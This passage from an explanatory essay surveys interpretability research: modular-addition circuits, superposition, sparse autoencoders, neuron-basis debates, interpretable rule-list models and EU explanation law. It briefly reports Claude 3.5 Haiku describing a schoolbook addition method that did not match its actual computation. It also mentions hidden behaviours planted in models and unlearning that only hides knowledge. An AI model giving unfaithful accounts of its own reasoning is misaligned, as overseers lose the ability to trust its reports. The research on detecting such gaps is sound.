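A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score. With a single pointer, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network uses five. For each unit, they turn by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a circle. If all five pointers count equally, the scores for 100 + 50 of the correct answer, 37, and a wrong answer, 45, compare as follows.

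| Pointer | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The first pointer can hardly tell the two answers apart, but the total can.

### Replacing the network's parts with formulas

The first clue to this method was that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Such waves could be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues also examined the weights. The weights leading from the hidden layer's 512 neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each pointer. When they measured the neurons' activity along those patterns, the identities above accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of its variation.

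They then substituted their explanation for parts of the network, replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas that each used only one of the five frequencies. The network's error, which was tiny to begin with, rose by 3 per cent, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the error much larger. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the error by 70 per cent, so what the explanation left out was mostly noise. Researchers rarely test attribution scores this severely.

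The analysis also helped explain grokking, in which small networks, as they often do, get every training example right early on but fail on new ones until much later, when they suddenly succeed. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them, and found that the change underlying this sudden success was gradual. The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circular method, while its results on new pairs stayed poor. It discarded the memorised answers only after that. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favoured the circular method because it needs smaller weights than a memorised list. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks did not grok.

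Few networks are this easy to analyze. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. It also helped that mathematicians had described the network's method long before. The method can't be inferred from the task alone. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, can learn modular addition without trigonometric identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in another network, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

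### Neurons with several meanings

In early work on image networks, researchers found neurons that detected curves, wheels or snouts, and the connections between these neurons made sense. These findings encouraged hopes of understanding larger models in the same way. *Curve detectors* held that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse engineering whole networks.

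Many neurons seemed to have no single meaning. The best-known example responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard interpretation at the time, that the neuron was not detecting a feature shared by cats and cars. If a neuron's meaning changes from one input to the next, its connections are hard to interpret too.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, its proposed cause. Polysemantic neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. For example, two neurons could store three overlapping concepts.

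| Concept present | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer tests for a concept by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero. If only a cat is present, the test for "cat" gives 1 and the other two give 0, although each neuron responds to more than one concept. If a cat and a car appear together, their activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the tests for "cat" and "car" each give 0.5. If all three concepts appear, the activations cancel out and every test gives 0. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most pairs of things in the text that a language model processes.

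### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and that researchers should look for better ones. It proposed using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate the concepts that overlap in the first network's neurons.

Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer, a list of numbers x. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, whose entries are called features, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

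f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Df + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, x̂ is the reconstruction, and A, b, D and d are the numbers that training adjusts. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, with the constant λ setting how heavily. The sum of the two is usually lowest when the autoencoder has a feature for each thing that recurs in the text and leaves most features at zero most of the time. In the example with two neurons, a good autoencoder would find three features, one for each row of the table. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature, label it, and turn it up or down to see whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the label.

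*Towards Monosemanticity* reports that the method split a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. Anthropic was optimistic and said the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

However, a sparse autoencoder is itself a kind of surrogate model. Its features depend on the sparsity penalty λ and on the number of features researchers allow, and its reconstruction is never perfect. A feature with a clear label may describe the autoencoder better than it describes the model. Networks trained to be sparse from the start avoid this problem because they need no second network to interpret them.

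### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers applied a related method to the commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained features to reproduce what the model's layers do, not just to rebuild the activations. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and drew the result as a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer. To check a graph, they suppressed some of its features in the real model and tested whether the output changed as the graph implied.

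When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as somewhere in the low nineties. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

The model presumably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and to add by being trained to predict the right digits. Nothing in training required its description to match its method. Unlike the hint experiments, the tracing shows what the model did as well as what its explanation left out.

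The researchers judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person could use the graphs to follow how the model added two numbers, for example, but the researchers noted that even the successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing. The method also includes correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and it takes the model's attention as given, without explaining why the model attended to one word rather than another.

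### The doubts of 2025

In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team had tried using the autoencoders' features to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise one thing from a weighted sum of a network's activations. The team decided to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

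This was a fair test of using features to build detectors. If the features were the model's own concepts, a detector built from them should have worked well on unfamiliar requests, and it didn't. The result is weaker evidence about another use of features, which is discovering things nobody was looking for. A list of features might make that possible, whereas a probe can find only what someone has already thought to label.

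By December 2025, the team had shifted more generally from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes. Neel Nanda, who runs the team and had led the work on modular addition, called himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He described probes as simple and boring but effective.

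Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more generally in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that complex systems such as brains and the weather are hard to reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that nobody should expect to compress a model of many billions of numbers into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to work from the top down, starting with large patterns of activity and their connection to behaviour, much as psychologists study people without following individual neurons.

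Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument has the same gap as Weinberger's argument about messy worlds, because a large system may have a simple rule. Modular addition was such a case, though that task is known to have a simple rule. Writing a condolence letter may have no simple rule, and if it doesn't, the theorems on explanation length count against any account that is both complete and short. But meteorologists can explain why a storm formed without reducing the weather to a few mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott give a good reason to doubt that anyone will explain a whole language model, and a weaker one to doubt explanations of particular behaviours.

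### Were the neurons ever tangled?

Sparse autoencoders and much of the pessimism were based on the assumption that single neurons were unreadable. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped produce some of that evidence.

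Much of this work used InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that seemed to spread a car concept across unrelated dog neurons, storing it for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron reads that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the famous cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape found in both cats and cars.

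In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for studying it. After retraining the network with later design improvements, but with the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars of many kinds, where a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons would instead be expected to combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

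This is good evidence that a capable image network need not be tangled. Networks trained in other ways or for other tasks may be more tangled, so the language models matter more. Cammarata gives the following estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata considers each sign, or pole, separately.

| What the pole does | Estimated share |
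|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

In an earlier OpenAI project from 2023, which Cammarata had started, researchers could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by their most generous measure.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the final neuron, but it makes sense given how the neuron developed.

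The danger is that a patient observer can connect almost any two things by a chain of associations. Cammarata grants that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the overall score a rough indication, included partly because early readers wanted a number. A stricter test could compare which concepts share a neuron in different training runs. Under superposition, these combinations are largely accidental, so they should change from run to run. If they arise from the concepts themselves, similar combinations should recur.

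### Predicting what a neuron will do

A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), depends less on judgements of similarity. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they examined, and the researchers checked what the description could predict. Given the description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was easy because the other passages were random text. A description such as "Colorado" separates a page about Denver from a page about tax law, but might not separate it from a page about Utah.

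A harder test resembled the one for the adding network. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then inserted activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description alone. For strong activations, this fixed 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much of what these neurons do, though less than the formulas did for the adding network. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

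Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* examines what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that was active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John, and in both cases the neuron made the model more likely to write "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by these inputs, and an automatic description of what activated it didn't mention the name.

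Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron contributes using the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This does not show that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron could add unrelated concepts at different times. But it is useful for someone tracing a single answer, because a neuron seldom needs two labels at once.

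### Objections to the October essay

According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review collected reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but thought it changed little for interpretability as a whole. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

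Potts made his comment before Goodfire published its tests, and "hunch" describes the essay's estimates better than it describes those tests. His second point still holds. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be true, because Cammarata counts neurons whose job someone can name, while Hilton's figure is about how much of a model's workings anyone understands. There is no agreed way to measure that. Someone could label each of the 433 neurons in the adding network with its frequency and still not know that the network adds, because the explanation lay in how the sines and cosines combined.

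Cammarata concedes some of this, saying that the findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### From labels to an explanation

A short list of labels for each word would help, but the lists are long. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations on each token while the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that 320 neurons remained in each layer, not counting a part of the model that was always left on. In a model with 40 such layers, that would be 12,800 activations for a single token, about as many as the multiplications in the small loan network.

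This gets worse in larger models. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. A labelled activation is far more informative than a bare multiplication, and most questions concern only some of the activations, but someone still has to find out which ones.

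Switching neurons off one at a time can miss them. Suppose two neurons in the loan network have reliable labels, "moved recently" and "new to credit", and the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 20 per cent.

| Neurons left on | Applicant's estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Both | 23% |
| Only "moved recently" | 22% |
| Only "new to credit" | 22% |
| Neither | 14% |

Switching off either neuron alone hardly changes the estimate, so neither seems important, but switching off both would lead the lender to approve her. With two neurons an analyst can try every combination, but with 300 there are too many to try. Shone and Dunlap found something similar in real models, where making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. The neurons involved generally stood for related concepts, so an analyst can use the labels to guess which combinations to test.

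Changes to a model can also have combined effects that are hard to predict from their separate effects. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports experiments with steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers often treat such a vector as representing one concept, and expect a stronger vector to produce more of that concept. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained pairs of vectors that each worked for their own task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. He searched for these vectors deliberately, so the results show that correct labels for individual vectors can fail to predict their combined effect, but not how often labels fail like this in ordinary use.

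*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), compares Goodfire's results with the field's original aims, which included explaining harmful behaviour and anticipating it. The second is harder, because researchers base their labels on text they have already examined. In the classifier that mistook every orange object for a basketball, a neuron's "basketball" label would have passed every test on the original pictures but failed on a picture of an orange traffic cone.

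Labelled neurons are already useful for limited purposes. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits DeepMind's experience with probes. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training. And they helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it, which is easy to miss when reading the model's answers.

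Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason for the change is that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so people who read only the model's text may miss more of how it reached an answer.

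## How models built to be understood compare with opaque ones

Working out what a trained network does is laborious and usually only partly successful. The alternative is to build a model that people can follow from the start, like the points score. How attractive this is depends mainly on how much accuracy is lost. The LessWrong essay that called machine learning fundamentally unexplainable uses a thought experiment to argue that the loss is rarely worth it.

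Suppose a program looks for cancerous cells in microscope images. Two protein clusters, A and B, indicate cancer, and in cancerous cells they almost always appear together. A has an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.99 and B has one of 0.989, which means that for a random pair of one cancerous and one non-cancerous cell, A has a 99% chance of scoring the cancerous cell higher and B has a 98.9% chance. But B is big, black and ugly, while even a skilled oncologist could mistake A for harmless tissue. The program gives A slightly more weight, but doctors would find the program more convincing if it relied on B.

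The essay argues that anyone who wouldn't give up 0.001 of AUC for a more convincing reason shouldn't give up an unknown amount of accuracy for explainability. It adds that, as a rule of thumb, working on explainability lowers accuracy, because it uses researchers' time and computing power that could have gone into improving the model.

One reader replied that the program relying on A is already explainable. Anyone can see that it looks for A and can check how often A means cancer, even if doctors dislike how the answer looks. The example therefore shows that pleasing people can reduce accuracy, not that models people can follow are less accurate. It also treats the difference of 0.001 as real, but in practice so small a difference may well disappear when someone repeats the test on other patients.

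### The case for doing without black boxes

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Part of the argument, similar to Rao's later gap theorem, is that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one person in ten, who has no way of knowing.

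This is a good argument against surrogate models presented as stand-ins for the whole black box, but not against narrower explanations, such as what would have changed one applicant's result.

Rudin also points out that a surrogate can imitate a model well and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to defendants' COMPAS scores for the risk of reoffending. Race helped predict the scores even after allowing for age and criminal record, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, and if COMPAS combines them in a way that a linear model can't reproduce, race will seem to explain some of the remaining variation in the scores.

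The other part of Rudin's argument is that interpretable models are often just as accurate. A program called CORELS learned the following rules from records of defendants in Florida. A judge would apply the first one that fits:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. If the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
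3. If the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The constant λ sets how much a rule must reduce error on the training data to be worth adding. At 0.005, each additional rule must remove at least half a percentage point of error. Finding the best list is a hard problem in general, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that, in ten tests on defendants who were not in the training data, the CORELS lists made correct predictions for 66.5 per cent on average, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS. The results varied by almost two points from one test to the next, so the two methods were effectively equal in accuracy.

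COMPAS was fairly easy to match. Experts designed it from questionnaires without using machine learning, and it seems to be secret rather than complicated. The comparison therefore shows that courts gain little accuracy from the secrecy, but it is weaker evidence about complex models. Like COMPAS, the short list of rules wrongly predicted an arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones, although none of its rules uses race. Anyone who objects can at least see which rules produce the difference.

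Short rule lists are also less prone to clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks get each fact wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With the three facts in the rule list, about 3 per cent will.

A 2018 competition held by FICO provided a fairer test. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted just as well as black boxes on the competition's data, and a team that included Rudin won a prize for submitting one.

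### Many good models for the same data

Rudin explains such results using the Rashomon set, all the models that predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can follow.

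Limited data enlarge the set of models that seem about equally accurate. If a lender tests a model on 1,000 applicants and it predicts correctly for 80 per cent of them, that figure will typically be off by about 1.3 points through chance alone. A model that scored 79 per cent on the same test might be just as good.

Noise, meaning variation that the recorded facts can't predict, makes it larger still. People stop repaying because they fall ill, lose their jobs or get divorced, and a loan application records none of this in advance. Of two applicants with identical records, one may repay and the other may not. A complicated model can fit these accidents in the training data, but that doesn't help it predict whether the next applicant will repay. The subtle patterns that only a complicated model could use are also hard to tell apart from accidents, so a simpler model that ignores them may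 predict almost as well.

In Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (August 2026), Rudin said that several proofs now show why simple models perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy. Rudin had presented this as a theory in 2018. The examples Rudin gave in the interview were loans, criminal risk and many problems in health care, where the data "can't support that level of complexity".

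The argument is much weaker where there is little noise. People rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat, so a model that picks up finer details can keep improving. A large Rashomon set also may not contain a simple model. Networks that start training from different random weights may recognise photographs about equally well, but that doesn't mean a points table could do the same.

Rashomon sets also limit what an explanation of a single model can show. The points score and the decision tree refused the same applicant for different reasons, and both could belong to the same set. If her time at the address matters in one good model but not in another, explaining only one won't establish whether it is needed to predict default. Rudin suggests examining the whole set to find out which facts matter in every good model, in only some, or in none.

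### The size of the gap

Many recent comparisons use additive models, which have the form

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve that training fits to the data, such as one showing how estimated risk changes with time at the current address. A points table is an additive model whose curves are step functions. People can look at each curve separately and add up the values for any applicant. One widely used version, the explainable boosting machine, can also include terms for pairs of inputs.

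*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an explainable boosting machine with nine other models on survey data about heart disease. In one version of the test, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and the best opaque model scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 0.005 as unimportant. The opaque model took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

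The gap is sometimes larger. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The black box would put 17 more pairs out of every 1,000 in the right order, compared with one more in the cancer example.

That study also includes a defence of black boxes with explanations. The researchers built a predictor from the explanations and found that it was only slightly less accurate than the black box. They concluded that a user could keep the black box's accuracy and still see most of what an interpretable model would have shown. This is useful evidence that the explanations capture the main patterns in the predictions. But ProPublica's surrogate shows that imitating a model's predictions well doesn't prove that the model relies on the features in the explanation.

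Other results fall between these two. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that is built to be interpretable. The network matched XGBoost, a popular opaque method that adds up many decision trees, on two data sets and came slightly below it on three. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that an additive version of a transformer predicted about as well as its opaque counterpart. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two earlier studies with similar results. In one, interpretable models lost a limited amount of performance on 16 drug-research tasks. The other examined real policy problems and found no direct trade-off between interpretability and performance.

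Interpretable models also differ from one another in accuracy and training time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines did best, and plain linear models, which are among the easiest to read, were near the bottom. For yes-or-no predictions, most of the methods were hard to tell apart in accuracy. A lender who insists on the simplest possible model may give up more accuracy than one who is willing to read the curves of an explainable boosting machine. A method that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long to train as the ordinary method. The study did not test any black boxes, so its results don't measure the gap between interpretable and opaque models.

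A newer approach uses language models to write the rules. In Baker's *It's 2025* (2025), one language model revises a set of plain-English rules using examples that the current rules got right and wrong, and a second applies the rules to each case. Groups of three such rule sets, voting by majority, were more accurate than seven established interpretable methods on five of six small data sets. Baker disguised the *Titanic* survival data as medical data so that the models couldn't use what they already knew. On that data, the groups were right 78 per cent of the time, against 76 or 77 for the best established method. On German credit records, however, they were right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 69 per cent from always predicting the more common outcome. A person can read the rules, but an opaque model still applies them and may not follow them exactly.

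All these comparisons use fixed data, which Rudin thinks is unfair to interpretable models. While helping to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin first tried a black box, and its suggestions for repairs made no sense. The records were messy, and some dated from the nineteenth century. Different methods performed within 1 per cent of one another on the same data, but the engineers could read the simple models and spot mistakes in both the models and the records. Correcting these mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the method had. This is a participant's account of one project, but benchmarks on fixed data do leave out the improvement that comes from correcting errors a readable model helps people find.

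### Photographs and text

A points table for photographs would need a row for every pixel, and the brightness of one pixel is almost useless for telling whether the picture shows a cat. A model would first have to find useful features such as ears and whiskers, and people can't write down the rules for finding them. Language presents the same difficulty, and no model small enough for a person to follow performs nearly as well as a modern language model.

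For classifying photographs, Rudin proposes a network that makes part of its reasoning visible. During training, the network picks out typical parts of the training pictures, called prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify the bird in a new picture, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble these prototypes and adds up the evidence for each species. Rudin reports that such networks are roughly as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from.

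The prototypes are part of the calculation, an advantage over a saliency map produced afterwards. But a deep network still computes how similar two heads are, in a way a person can't follow. Rudin counts the whole network as interpretable because its form is constrained in a way that is useful to someone, but it is only partly interpretable by the strictest definition.

For language, OpenAI researchers have tried to simplify the network itself. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron interacts with many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on computer code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

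The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest group of units that could do it alone, with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These groups, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the units in a circuit, the model did much worse at the task, which confirmed that it needed them.

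In one task, the model must end a text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, where the signal could be, for example, 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for everything else.

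| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short single list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Short list inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |

The average separates the two short lists correctly, but it is even lower for the long list than for the single list. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would mislead the model, and they did. Few explanations of networks have passed such a hard test. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

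The researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some units, especially in circuits for harder tasks, still served more than one function. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended this work to single weights and found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in ordinary models.

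Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser made it easier to interpret but less capable. Increasing the size improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think the computing required could be reduced, but that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

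Sparse models may be more useful for studying ordinary models than for replacing them. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with connections that translated between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quoted text with the other type of mark. But they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and in that case a sparse copy would not be simple either.

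### Deciding what accuracy is worth

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, agree with Rudin about post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". They object that different explanations can fit the same decision, that an explanation may not give the real reasons, and that it comes only after the decision. A loan applicant who relies on one may therefore change the wrong thing before reapplying, or blame the lender for something the model didn't do. They recommend interpretable models where appropriate, but hold that in some cases, including some in medicine, the most accurate model can't be interpretable. They want lawmakers to choose openly between accuracy and interpretability in such cases, instead of assuming that an added explanation avoids the choice.

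This is closer to Rudin's position than it sounds. Rudin denies that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and reports never having found a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box. Babic and Cohen's argument requires only that accuracy suffer in some cases. The evidence supports both claims, since the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models is often negligible for noisy tabular data and very large for language.

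Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Someone would have to decide how close counts as equal, as the heart disease researchers did when they chose a threshold of 0.005. Rudin also proposes a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

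The weaker rule would provide the figures needed for an open decision. If the AUCs were 0.917 for the black box and 0.900 for the readable model, a regulator could ask whether ranking 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000 was worth the loss of readability. It might not be for small loans, but many patients would reasonably prefer the black box for cancer screening, where a wrong ranking can mean a missed tumour.

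### What European law requires

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, though it imposes neither of Rudin's rules. The Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract had to go to court to get one. The credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get the formula, the value for each fact about her, and a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

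In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that when a fully automated decision significantly affects someone, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to that person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither the bare algorithm nor a description of every step is acceptable, and the company can't excuse itself by saying that its model is too complicated.

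Companies can't simply refuse by claiming a trade secret either. They must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling overrides an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The judgment doesn't require companies to publish their algorithms, use interpretable models or show that a simpler model would have been less accurate. The court accepts that it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, so a lender with an opaque network could probably comply by rerunning it with some of the applicant's data changed.

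In 2018, Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation under European law had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation must describe what the company did. But the court didn't set a test of faithfulness or an acceptable error rate, or consider whether scores from a method such as SHAP would be enough. An applicant who received such scores would still need someone with access to the model to check them.

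## Experiments on whether people understand and learn from explanations

The European court wants explanations that customers can understand, and Rudin's engineers found mistakes because they could read their model. Experiments can test whether seeing a model's workings usually helps people. Researchers can measure whether people predict the model's outputs correctly, follow its advice, and make better decisions with it. These outcomes often don't go together, even though someone who understands a model should know when to rely on it.

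### Flats with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in four online experiments to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum. One version used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 a square foot, while another used eight facts about each flat. All participants saw the predicted price, but only some saw the weights. Everyone saw the same flats and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

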